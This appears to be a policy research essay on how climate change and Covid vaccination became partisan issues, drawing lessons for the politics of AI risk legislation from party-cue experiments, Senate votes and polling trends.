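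Cues from the other party can matter as well. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments on an imaginary trade agreement, and people supported it less if their own party opposed it or the rival party favored it. The Democrats in Barber and Pope's study did not react this way to Trump. Most of their questions covered familiar subjects such as guns and taxes, on which they probably already had opinions, whereas nobody had an existing opinion about the imaginary agreement. An AI bill that few people have heard of is more like the trade agreement.

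### When voters resist

Some studies find weaker effects. Barber and Pope cite Kevin Mullinix's 2015 research, in which people did not blindly follow party cues on taxes and education, and a 2020 study by Alexander Agadjanian, in which cues had less influence when people learned that their own party was divided. A Republican who hears that Trump opposes an AI bill and that several Republican senators support it may have to think about the bill itself.

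Voters can also punish a politician who takes the wrong side. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans whether a candidate's stance on AI would make them more or less likely to support that candidate, and randomly varied the candidate's party and stance. In the states that Trump won most heavily, his voters reacted badly to Republicans who wanted to limit state AI laws, but in Democratic-leaning states, Republican voters favored such candidates. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal preemption, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Still, the result suggests a party label would not protect every Republican who takes the industry's side.

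However, party cues can also change opinions that people already hold. *Preempting polarization* cites a 2018 study by Satherley and colleagues on whether New Zealand should change its flag. Once the issue became political, people turned against a position they had previously backed. The large majorities for AI testing in today's polls might not survive a dispute between party leaders.

### Does AI risk meet the conditions?

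Cues should have most influence on subjects that people know little about, such as AI risk. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. When offered three explanations of how systems like ChatGPT work, only 24 percent of the control group correctly answered that they use prediction techniques, fewer than the third who would be right by guessing at random. Familiarity has grown since. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) found that 78 percent of Americans in early 2026 said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, though hearing about AI does not mean understanding audits or incident reports.

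The same survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic nominee, would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent said "about the same", a larger share than for any other area. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey but still very large, and it probably reflects opinions of Harris and Trump more than knowledge of AI policy.

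Party positions were still unsettled in 2026. In March, Sanders and Schneier (2026) observed in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that few leaders had taken a strong stand, but thought that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had begun to draw party lines. Republicans have received conflicting signals. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that Trump sided with the industry while prominent allies saw unrestrained AI as a threat to his program. By Agadjanian's reasoning, that disagreement should weaken any cue from Trump.

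Some partisan sorting over AI may already have begun. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Republicans had become more favorable toward them and Democrats much less favorable. The change followed Trump's return to office, which is consistent with cue-taking, but the companies' own behavior may also have changed people's minds. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican local officials were already less supportive of AI regulation in 2022 and 2023, which fits their party's general dislike of regulation.

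As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to tell people where party leaders stand on AI risk legislation and then measure whether this changes their own opinions. One of the closest, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), told Americans that either Democratic or Republican candidates had used AI deceptively, then asked whether AI rules should stress safety or innovation and whether governments should temporarily forbid the development of powerful systems. This does not test whether voters follow their party, because participants read about a party's misconduct, not its policy. A registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was scheduled to run from August to November 2026, but it asks people to reflect on parts of their identity, such as their economic position, and does not give them any party's view of a bill.

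An experiment by Battiston and colleagues tested the effects of political messages about AI without party labels. Respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an unnamed politician about AI, automation and jobs, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who began with a favorable view of the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and skeptics reacted more to the optimistic one, so the two groups moved closer together. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition.

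These results concern jobs rather than catastrophic risk, but they fit the finding of Druckman and his coauthors that arguments persuade people when the parties are not visibly opposed. They may also explain why politicians had avoided the subject, since discussing it changed opinions without rousing anyone. Attributing the same statements to a "Democratic senator" or "President Trump" could change the result, and this could be tested cheaply.

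### What owners and their rivals have reason to do

Owning an issue gives a party a reason to act on it. In Egan's data, a party that comes to power enacts major laws on the issues it owns. A party that owned AI safety would be more likely to give it scarce floor time, which could help bills that would otherwise die waiting for a vote.

A party also has reason to change the subject when its opponent's best issue comes up, because debating that issue reminds voters why they might prefer the opponent. The party gains little even by doing good work on the issue. President Bill Clinton's efforts to cut taxes for families in the 1990s barely reduced the Republican lead on taxes, and the Democratic lead on health care changed little after a Republican Congress passed George W. Bush's Medicare drug benefit in 2003.

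Issue ownership affects whether a rival will support a bill. In the worked example of parties A and B, B voted for A's bill because it expected 2 points of credit. If A's ownership of the issue cut that share to half a point, supporting the bill would be worth −1.5 to B and blocking it −1, so B would block the same bill. The party that owns an issue can therefore be the most eager to pass a law on it, yet make the law harder to pass by sponsoring it.

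The Medicare law shows that a party doesn't always avoid its rival's issues. Republicans expanded a program that voters associated with Democrats, perhaps hoping to lose fewer votes over health care rather than to gain an advantage on it. They could support an AI law for the same reason if the issue were hurting them badly enough.

The party that owns an issue may also refuse to compromise on it. In the mid-1970s, labor unions helped defeat a national health insurance plan because it fell short of universal coverage, even though Senator Edward Kennedy, the best-known Democratic advocate of health care, cosponsored it. Egan argues that activists are especially rigid on the issues their party owns, and that the party's lawmakers therefore respond less to shifts in public opinion on those issues. If safety advocates became as important to Democrats as the unions were on health care, they could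 push the party to act on AI but also keep it from accepting a modest law.

It isn't obvious which party would own AI safety. Republicans have the advantage on defense, which includes cyberattacks and weapons, while Democrats have it on the safety net, which includes help for workers who lose their jobs. *How New Issues Become Polarized* finds that the parties had room to cooperate on early AI policy while AI was not yet tied to subjects like these. Democrats in Congress have tried to claim the issue, but by the spring of 2026 voters did not clearly favor either party on it. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, said that either party could gain by persuading the public that it had the right approach. That gives each party a reason to write a bill now and to want the credit for it.

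## How did climate change become a partisan issue?

As with AI risk, politicians in both parties at first said that government should act on climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun, and George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to do something about it. As president he signed a United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it without a recorded vote. In 2022 Congress passed its largest climate law with no Republican votes.

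### From a unanimous vote to a divided House

On July 25, 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a nonbinding resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). It opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries but not developing ones such as China. The resolution had 65 sponsors, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997). Both senators who wanted a treaty, including John Kerry of Massachusetts, and senators who wanted none voted for it. The vote is therefore better evidence that senators feared a treaty's cost than that they agreed about warming.

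In December 1997, Vice President Al Gore flew to Kyoto to help finish a treaty that exempted developing countries from binding emissions limits. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate. Jon Krosnick and colleagues polled Americans before and after that autumn's debate. Average opinion had hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart.

In October 2003, Senators John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, brought mandatory limits on greenhouse gas emissions to a vote. President George W. Bush opposed the limits, and the Senate rejected them 43 to 55. AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003) reports that six Republicans voted in favor. McCain predicted that he and Lieberman would eventually win by rallying public opinion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's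 *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003).

In 2008, some prominent Republicans still supported action on climate change. John McCain, the party's presidential nominee, ran on cap and trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, in a television advertisement calling for action. Al Gore's advocacy group paid for the advertisement.

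In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by Democrats Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, 219 to 212, in a vote that split by region as well as party. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (2009) reports that the 44 Democrats who voted no mostly reflected the worries of farm areas and of coal-dependent states in the South and Midwest. The eight Republicans who voted yes came mainly from coastal states.

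### The Senate talks of 2010

Kerry, Lieberman and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then spent more than six months writing a Senate bill to cut emissions 17 percent below 2005 levels by 2020. To attract industry and Republicans, it offered loan guarantees for nuclear plants. It would also have preempted state and some federal limits on greenhouse gases for companies that met the bill's standards, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI 2010).

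The three senators planned to present the bill on Monday, April 26, 2010, with business, religious and military leaders beside them. Graham withdrew the Saturday before because Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, wanted to take up immigration first, which Graham called a "cynical political ploy". According to WBUR's *Climate Bill On Hold Over Senate Dispute* (2010), Reid was trailing in his race for reelection in Nevada, where Latino voters were important, and an immigration bill would force Republicans to choose between those voters and their party's base. Samuelsohn's *Senate Sponsors Scramble to Save Climate Bill After Lost Weekend* (2010) reports that Reid and Graham argued by phone on Saturday afternoon and issued competing statements.

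Graham had worked out an immigration reform plan with Chuck Schumer, as Energy Daily pointed out, but he objected to the timing, which would expose his party to blame six months before the midterms. He had also faced blame on climate earlier that month, when Fox News used White House sources for a story that presented him as the senator pushing a gas tax, as Ryan Lizza later recounted in The New Yorker.

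Reid wanted credit on immigration, and Graham wanted to avoid blame for it. The climate bill suffered because it and the immigration bill needed the same weeks of floor time and some of the same senators, not because anyone in this dispute was fighting over credit for the climate bill.

The climate bill might well have failed even with Graham's support. Democrats held 59 seats, so his vote would have brought them to 60 only if no coal-state Democrat defected. Kerry and Lieberman released the bill without him in May. In June Graham said he would vote against it, citing new limits on offshore drilling, and in July Reid gave up on passing it.

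In 2022, Democrats passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, through budget reconciliation. The law subsidized clean energy with tax credits and did not cap emissions, but no Republican voted for it. In 2025, Republicans used the same procedure to end or shorten many of the credits.

| Vote | Democrats (for–against) | Republicans (for–against) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrd-Hagel resolution, Senate, 1997 | all for | all for | agreed, 95–0 |
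| McCain-Lieberman limits, Senate, 2003 | 36–10 | 6–45 | failed, 43–55 |
| Waxman-Markey bill, House, 2009 | 211–44 | 8–168 | passed, 219–212 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, Senate, 2022 | 50–0 | 0–50 | passed, 51–50 |
| One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Senate, 2025 | 0–47 | 50–3 | passed, 51–50 |

The 2009 party totals come from ProPublica's *House Vote 477*. One independent supported the 2003 limits. In the last two rows, independents who sit with the Democrats count as Democrats, and the vice president broke a tie.

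### How far voters moved apart

Each March, the polling company Gallup asks Americans when they think the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the share in each party who said the effects had already begun. Figures through 2010 come from *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011), and the latest come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

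| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

The gaps through 2010 use unrounded figures. McCright and Dunlap appear to count people who lean toward a party as members of it, whereas Gallup treats them as independents, so the 2026 gap may be slightly too large for a strict comparison. Gallup's series on the cause of warming has the same trend. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans blamed human pollution, a gap of 20 points. In 2026, the figures were 90 and 28 percent, a gap of 62 points.

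Voters also disagree about what government should do. In a Pew survey from March 2026, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted more federal action. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the ten years Pew has asked the question, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

Any explanation based on credit has to account for the timing. By March 2008, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether warming had begun was already 33 points, about halfway from its 2001 level to its 2026 level. A Republican was president then, and Congress was not close to passing a limit on emissions. The advertisement with Pelosi and Gingrich and the fights of 2009 and 2010 came after the two parties' voters had moved well apart.

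### What divided them

McCright and Dunlap describe an organized campaign by conservative foundations and think tanks, which mobilized after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro because they feared it would lead to worldwide regulation. With support from oil and coal companies, they promoted a small number of scientists who doubted that warming was a serious problem. Reporters who felt obliged to present both sides gave these scientists more attention than was warranted by their research. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, the party's leaders promoted these scientists too.

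The study's statistical analysis pools ten Gallup polls of about 1,000 adults each to estimate how well party predicted people's beliefs, holding constant ideology, education, income, religion and other traits. The coefficients imply that a Democrat's odds of believing that warming had begun were about 1.2 times those of an otherwise similar Republican in 2001 and about 4.6 times in 2010. But the model doesn't include industry spending or think tank activity, so it doesn't show that the campaign caused the split.

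In a 2016 study, Justin Farrell analyzed about 40,000 texts from 164 organizations that opposed climate action and found that those with corporate funding were more likely to write polarizing material. This is good evidence about how the funding affected what the organizations wrote, but not about how many voters the material persuaded.

One of McCright and Dunlap's results suggests that people were following their party's leaders. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think warming had begun, by 19 points among Americans without a college degree and by 34 points among graduates. If the parties had disagreed simply because voters lacked information, the gap should have been smaller among graduates. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and likewise concluded that people sorted by party only as they learned about the issue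 and their leaders' positions.

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), by Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, compared public concern from 2002 to 2010 with leaders' cues, the economy, the weather, news coverage and scientific reports. Leaders' cues and the economy had the largest effects, and scientific information had very little. According to State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University publication, the analysis explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in concern. Carmichael and Brulle's later paper, *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, extended the data to 2013. It also found that leaders mattered and scientific information did not, but unlike the first paper, it found that weather had an effect.

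The 80 percent figure refers to changes in the whole public's concern, which can rise or fall without the parties moving apart. Leaders also watch polls, so some of the influence probably ran from voters to politicians. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, gives better evidence about the partisan divide. Conservatives who followed the news more were more skeptical of climate change, but following the news had no effect on their doubts about evolution. General distrust of science doesn't easily explain this difference, because it should produce doubts about both.

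Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republican voters were also reacting against Democrats, whereas most accounts assume that they followed Republican leaders. The study used software to measure party cues in news coverage and compared these with climate skepticism in nearly 200 polls, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001. Cues from Democratic leaders were more strongly associated with skepticism than cues from Republican leaders, including among Republicans. In 2018, Merkley and Stecula had found that Republican leaders appeared in climate coverage less often than Democrats and sent mixed messages until Barack Obama became president. Republicans who followed the news in those years were therefore more likely to learn the views of Democrats such as Al Gore than those of their own party.

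Democratic leaders talk most about climate when they are proposing rules, so Republicans may have been reacting to the rules rather than to what the leaders said. To separate the two, Merkley and Stecula also ran a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans, and it supported their account. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so the sample was not representative of the country. The result still fits Ma and Miles's experiments on the imaginary trade agreement.

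If Merkley and Stecula are right, credit claiming can polarize an issue even when nobody refuses a deal. Al Gore made a film about climate change, won a Nobel Prize for his work on it and became the best-known advocate for addressing it. His advocacy drew attention to the issue, but may also have led Republican voters to see it as a Democratic cause.

### How much was rivalry over credit?

Some Republicans rejected terms they had once accepted, which is one sign of a fight over credit. McCain opposed the Waxman-Markey bill a year after campaigning on cap and trade, and Gingrich testified against it. But by then the country had entered a severe recession. Research described in Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) found that online searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment was rising. Between March 2008 and March 2009, the share of people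 who thought warming had begun fell by 11 points among Republicans and 8 points among Democrats. A drop in both parties looks more like the effect of the economy than a reaction to a new Democratic president.

A stronger test is what Republicans did when they would have received the credit themselves. They held the White House and both chambers from 2003 through 2006, in 2017 and 2018, and from 2025, but did not limit greenhouse gas emissions by law in any of those periods. Unlike positions on the federal borrowing limit, their position on climate mostly did not depend on who was in power, which suggests they objected to the policy itself.

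Cost and ideology explain that objection better. The research in Legal Planet also found that conservative representatives from poor districts with high carbon emissions voted against carbon rules. Conservatives dislike regulation in general, and limits on emissions would affect most of the economy. But ideology cannot be the whole explanation, because Republicans take some environmental problems seriously. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 38 percent of them worried a great deal about pollution of drinking water, compared with 6 percent for global warming (UPI, 2026).

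In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the sociologist Theda Skocpol argues that bargaining failed in 2009 and 2010 because pressure from conservative activists and voters had made compromise impossible for Republican politicians by 2007. Environmental groups, she argues, kept negotiating with business leaders and Republican senators anyway and neglected to build support around the country. If she is right, few of Graham's Republican colleagues would have joined him, whatever the Senate took up first.

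Nobody revived the bill in the lame-duck session of 2010, after the campaign was over, which also suggests that electoral rivalry was not the main reason it failed. Rivalry did break up the talks in April, but it is hard to find enough votes it changed to explain the defeat. It probably had a larger effect on public opinion, through the prominence of Democratic leaders.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

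The senators behind the Byrd-Hagel objection feared that a treaty would restrain American industry while China went on as before, and opponents of AI rules make the same argument about frontier models. The 2010 bill also used preemption to bargain with companies, offering them relief from other regulators in return for accepting federal limits, much as sponsors of AI bills offer relief from state laws.

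The costs of carbon limits and AI safety rules fall on different people. Carbon limits raise the price of energy that every household uses and threaten jobs in particular places, which is why 44 House Democrats could vote against their own party's bill. Testing and audits for frontier models would directly burden a few very rich companies, and few legislators represent a town that would lose its main employer because of them. Those companies could still pay for a campaign like the one McCright and Dunlap describe, and could argue that slower AI progress would make everyone poorer. A long pause in AI development would resemble a carbon limit more than an audit would, because far more businesses and investors would lose money.

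Harm from AI might also become visible much sooner. Warming causes damage over decades, through heat waves and floods that might have happened in some form anyway. In the Pew survey, only a fifth of Republicans said climate change was harming people. But experience does have some effect. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans told Gallup the winter had been unusually warm, the share who worried a great deal about warming was at least five points higher than the year before. An AI system that helped someone shut down a hospital network could cause damage in a day, and investigators might be able to name the system and its developer. A senator who had blocked a testing bill would then face much more political risk than one who blocked a carbon bill in 2010.

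Even so, people can agree that something terrible happened and disagree about why. The developer might blame the attacker, who might have used several models. Voters would have to weigh those explanations themselves if party leaders had not yet taken sides, but otherwise most would hear an explanation from their own party first.

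## How did vaccination become a partisan issue?

Covid-19 was a sudden disaster with an obvious cause, and the Republican administration in office when it arrived paid for much of the work on a vaccine. Republicans could have expected their voters to welcome the vaccine. Yet *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan et al., 2023) cites figures showing that 91 percent of Democrats and only 62 percent of Republicans had gotten a shot by October 2021.

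### Small differences before 2020

The parties' voters had mostly agreed about childhood vaccines. In 2019, 79 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of all adults said schools should require healthy children to get the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, according to Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025). Polls also suggested that Democrats and Republicans got vaccinated at about the same rates before the pandemic, as Motta (2023) notes in *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?*

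New vaccines divided the parties more, and which party was less willing to take them depended on who was president. In 2003, under George W. Bush, Democrats were about 10 points less willing than Republicans to take a smallpox vaccine. In 2009, under Barack Obama, Republicans were about 10 points less willing than Democrats to take a swine flu vaccine.

Donald Trump had also criticized vaccines on Twitter before he became president. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes an experiment in which 316 people read either those tweets or his tweets about golf. The vaccine tweets made his supporters more hesitant about vaccines.

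### Operation Warp Speed and the 2020 campaign

In May 2020 the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to develop Covid vaccines and to manufacture doses before regulators authorized them. Republican interest in a vaccine was already falling. *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy* (Fridman, Gershon and Gneezy, 2021) reports a monthly survey that followed the same group of people, initially 1,018, from March to August 2020. In March, before any state had told people to stay home, Democrats rated a future vaccine 5.4 on a seven-point scale and Republicans 4.6. Republicans' ratings then declined while Democrats' stayed about the same. The participants were recruited on Mechanical Turk and were not nationally representative, but the survey shows that a partisan divide could grow under a Republican president and without a vaccine mandate.

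In the fall, Trump suggested that a vaccine might be ready by Election Day. Prominent Democrats questioned whether he would wait until it was safe. At the vice-presidential debate in October, Kamala Harris said she would be first in line if doctors recommended a vaccine, but that if only Trump did, "I'm not taking it." Democrats had fair reason to worry about political pressure on regulators, but they also had an electoral reason to raise doubts, since a vaccine before the election would have been the largest achievement of Trump's term.

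As the 2020 presidential election approached, Republicans became more willing to get vaccinated against COVID-19 and Democrats became less willing. Both trends reversed after Joe Biden won. The political scientist Matt Motta described these shifts, drawing on five national surveys with 4,998 respondents in total, in *How political leaders could persuade more Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccination* (Anchorage Daily News, 2020).

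Pfizer announced successful trial results on November 9, 2020, six days after the election. Trump accused the Food and Drug Administration and Democrats of trying to deny him a "Vaccine WIN" before the vote. Pfizer had paid for its own research, but the government had agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of doses in advance, so both the company and the government could claim some credit. Biden thanked the scientists. In December, when he got his first shot on television, he said the Trump administration deserved some credit for Operation Warp Speed.

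By then Biden had promised 100 million shots in his first 100 days. Trump and his wife got vaccinated at the White House in January without telling the public. A Democrat would be the most visible person asking Americans to take vaccines that a Republican program had produced.

### The change of president and the mandates

Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Politics in Public Health*, compared daily vaccinations of people aged 65 and over in 2,711 counties before and after Biden took office on January 20, 2021, accounting for vaccine supply and Covid cases. The relationship between a county's vote and its vaccination rate had been stable before the inauguration, but the gap between Trump-voting and Biden-voting counties widened within days of it. Their main estimate implies that the daily rate fell by about 16 percent in a county that Trump had won by 20 points, relative to an evenly split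 county. The change was barely detectable in counties that had switched between the parties since 2000.

Much of the new gap came from Democrats who had distrusted the vaccine under Trump and trusted the same vaccine under Biden, rather than from Republicans suddenly turning against it. The share of people refusing it fell in almost every state in the month after the inauguration, but by more than eight points in California and only about three in Texas. In a panel survey covering five states, Jamieson, Romer and colleagues (2021) found in *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift* that Democrats' willingness rose over the winter while Republicans' stayed roughly steady. Motta's surveys showed Republicans becoming much less willing, but he questioned about 1,000 new people each time, so the panel gives better evidence of how individuals changed.

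*Behind political affiliation* compares counties by how they voted in the last four presidential elections. Safe Democratic counties had higher vaccination rates than safe Republican ones throughout the vaccination campaign, with swing counties in between, and the gap kept widening after spring 2021. By early fall, counties that had voted heavily for Trump had Covid death rates nearly three times as high as counties that had voted heavily for Biden.

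In September 2021, Biden announced that large employers would have to require vaccination or regular testing. Republicans generally opposed vaccine requirements for particular groups and for the whole population, according to *An Experimental Study on how Messaging from CDC Affects Attitudes*. The Supreme Court blocked the employer rule in January 2022 but allowed a vaccine requirement for many health care workers.

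### From Covid shots to school rules

Republican support for requiring the MMR vaccine in schools fell from 79 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2023 and 52 percent in 2025, while Democrats' views barely changed. In 2025, 78 percent of Republicans still told Pew Research Center that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, down from 91 percent in 2016.

A 2025 survey of parents by KFF, a health policy research organization, found even broader agreement. About eight in ten supported state laws that require students to be vaccinated against measles and polio, with some exceptions, and large majorities in both parties considered the vaccines safe and important. Support was probably higher because KFF surveyed only parents and its question described existing law, including the exceptions.

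Government policy changed more than most parents' opinions did. Trump returned to office in 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr. health secretary. Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, had run for president as a Democrat and then as an independent before endorsing Trump. In August 2025 his department canceled nearly $500 million of work on vaccines that use mRNA, the technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna shots. Early in 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut the number of immunizations it recommended for children from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*.

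Courts blocked earlier changes of this kind. In August 2026, Trump signed another order, which called for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) predicted little immediate effect, partly because states were increasingly setting vaccine policy without following federal advice. Florida planned to end its school vaccine requirements. In September, Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the agency had largely stopped issuing new vaccine recommendations.

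### Could Republican leaders have kept their voters?

Several experiments tested whether endorsements could change people's minds. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) describes an online experiment with 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Some saw a short video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, and others saw an expert present facts about it. Compared with a control group, those who saw Trump were 85 percent more likely to answer yes rather than no when asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. That figure is a ratio, not a change in percentage points, and it comes from a small sample.

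*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) found less encouraging results. In October 2020, the researchers asked 14,946 people whether they would take a free, safe and effective vaccine, and told some of them who had endorsed it. They repeated the experiment around April 2021 with 7,249 people who had not gotten a shot. The table shows how some endorsements changed the share of people who said they were likely to get vaccinated.

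| Endorser | Date | Who took part | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | October 2020 | all adults | −9.2 |
| Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert | October 2020 | all adults | +5.5 |
| Joe Biden | April 2021 | unvaccinated adults | −9.7 |
| Barack Obama | April 2021 | unvaccinated adults | −10.9 |

In 2020, Trump's endorsement made Democrats less willing to get vaccinated and strong Republicans more willing. No endorsement, including Trump's, clearly helped in the 2021 experiment. By then, many of the people an endorsement might have persuaded had already gotten vaccinated, so the 2020 and 2021 groups are not directly comparable.

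People may not act on the intentions they report in surveys, so Larsen and colleagues tested the effect of a Trump endorsement on actual vaccinations. They made a 27-second advertisement from news clips in which Trump recommended the vaccine. They chose 2,168 counties where no more than half of residents had completed their shots, leaving out the largest counties and all of Texas. They randomly assigned 1,083 of them to receive the advertisement on YouTube in the second half of October 2021. It ran 11.6 million times and reached about 6 million viewers for just under $100,000.

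The average county in the advertising group recorded about 103 more first doses than it otherwise would have, or about 104,000 across the group. At roughly one dollar per vaccination, the advertisement would be much cheaper than cash payments or lotteries. But the estimate is uncertain. Its standard error was 79 doses, and its p-value was 0.097 on a one-tailed test, which assumes that the advertisement could not have reduced vaccinations. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value. The result also lost statistical significance in an analysis that measured vaccination as a share of residents and gave larger counties more weight.

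The advertisement worked better in counties where Trump had won less than 69.4 percent of the vote than in his strongest counties, where neighbors may have disapproved more of vaccination. The trial also cannot show that Trump himself made the difference, because it did not include an equally good advertisement without him.

These experiments suggest that Republican leaders could have persuaded some of their voters, especially early on. But the advertisement raised the vaccination rate in the average county by only about 0.6 percentage points, while the gap between the parties was 29 points.

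### Why Republicans did not hold on to their achievement

Theories of credit claiming imply that a party should defend a popular program it started and encourage its voters to value it. Republicans had the best claim to credit for the COVID-19 vaccine, but they became more skeptical of it than Democrats. Opposition to mandates, the change of president and distrust of experts might each explain this.

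Mandates changed the question from whether a vaccine was worth taking to whether a government or employer could require it, but the partisan gap had opened long before Biden announced the employer rule in September 2021. Baxter-King and colleagues asked 10,298 unvaccinated people to imagine going to a restaurant, concert or game, or taking a trip, and told some of them that they would need proof of vaccination. In most cases, the requirement slightly increased willingness to get a shot, and it didn't consistently divide people by party. Losing a job is a much harsher penalty than missing a concert, so the experiment doesn't show that the employer rule was harmless.

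Pandemic mandates explain the decline in support for school vaccine requirements better than doubts about the vaccines do. Pew's 2025 figures imply that at least a quarter of Republicans think the MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks but do not support requiring it for school. These Republicans may have come to see any vaccine requirement as the kind of government power they opposed during the pandemic.

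The change of president fits the timing of early 2021 and the earlier reversals over smallpox and swine flu. It fits 2025 less well, because a Republican was president again, yet Republican support for school requirements had continued to fall. However, 2025 is not a clean test, because the new administration was itself raising doubts about vaccines, which gave Republicans who trusted it less reason to support the requirements.

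Distrust of experts probably made Republicans easier to turn against vaccination. They already had less favorable attitudes toward vaccines in general in March 2020, and *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes research after the 2016 election in which Trump voters were more hesitant than other people. But most Republicans supported school requirements in 2019, so distrust alone cannot explain the later change. Distrust also grew during the pandemic. Among unvaccinated Republicans, the share with a great deal of confidence in their own doctor's advice about the vaccine fell from 35 to 23 percent between spring and late summer 2021, while about 40 percent had that much confidence in Trump's. Some of the drop may have come from more trusting people getting vaccinated and leaving the group.

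It was also hard for Trump to get credit for the vaccine because he had spent much of 2020 telling his supporters that the virus was not a major threat. In Fridman and colleagues' survey, Democrats grew more worried about Covid between March and August and Republicans did not. People give a politician little credit for solving a problem they think is exaggerated or not real. When Trump recommended vaccination at events in late 2021, some of his supporters booed. Continuing to claim credit for the vaccine then risked annoying the voters he most needed.

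The change of president probably did the most to widen the partisan gap over vaccination in early 2021, and the fight over mandates did the most to extend it to school policy. Both had more effect because many Republicans did not think COVID-19 was dangerous enough to justify vaccination or mandates.

### When the next president enforces an AI law

A similar sequence is possible for AI. Suppose Trump signs a law in 2028 that requires testing of frontier models, and a Democrat takes office in January 2029. The new administration would decide which tests count and whether to delay a release. Republicans who supported Trump's law might see the first delay as a Democratic attack on an American company, and Trump would have little reason to defend it. The same could happen to the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies.

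One AI program has already survived a change of president. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but his administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name and mission gave Republicans a version they could call their own. Because the center has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation, its survival doesn't show how companies or voters would react if a new president used an inherited power to block a model's release.

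AI legislation has an advantage over vaccination because it does not depend on the cooperation of millions of people. Skeptical voters could defeat a vaccination campaign by staying home, but a testing requirement would bind a few companies whether or not voters liked it. Partisan opponents would have to act through Congress, by cutting the agency's budget or weakening the law. But an unpopular decision about one model could turn people against milder rules they had previously accepted, as happened with school vaccines.

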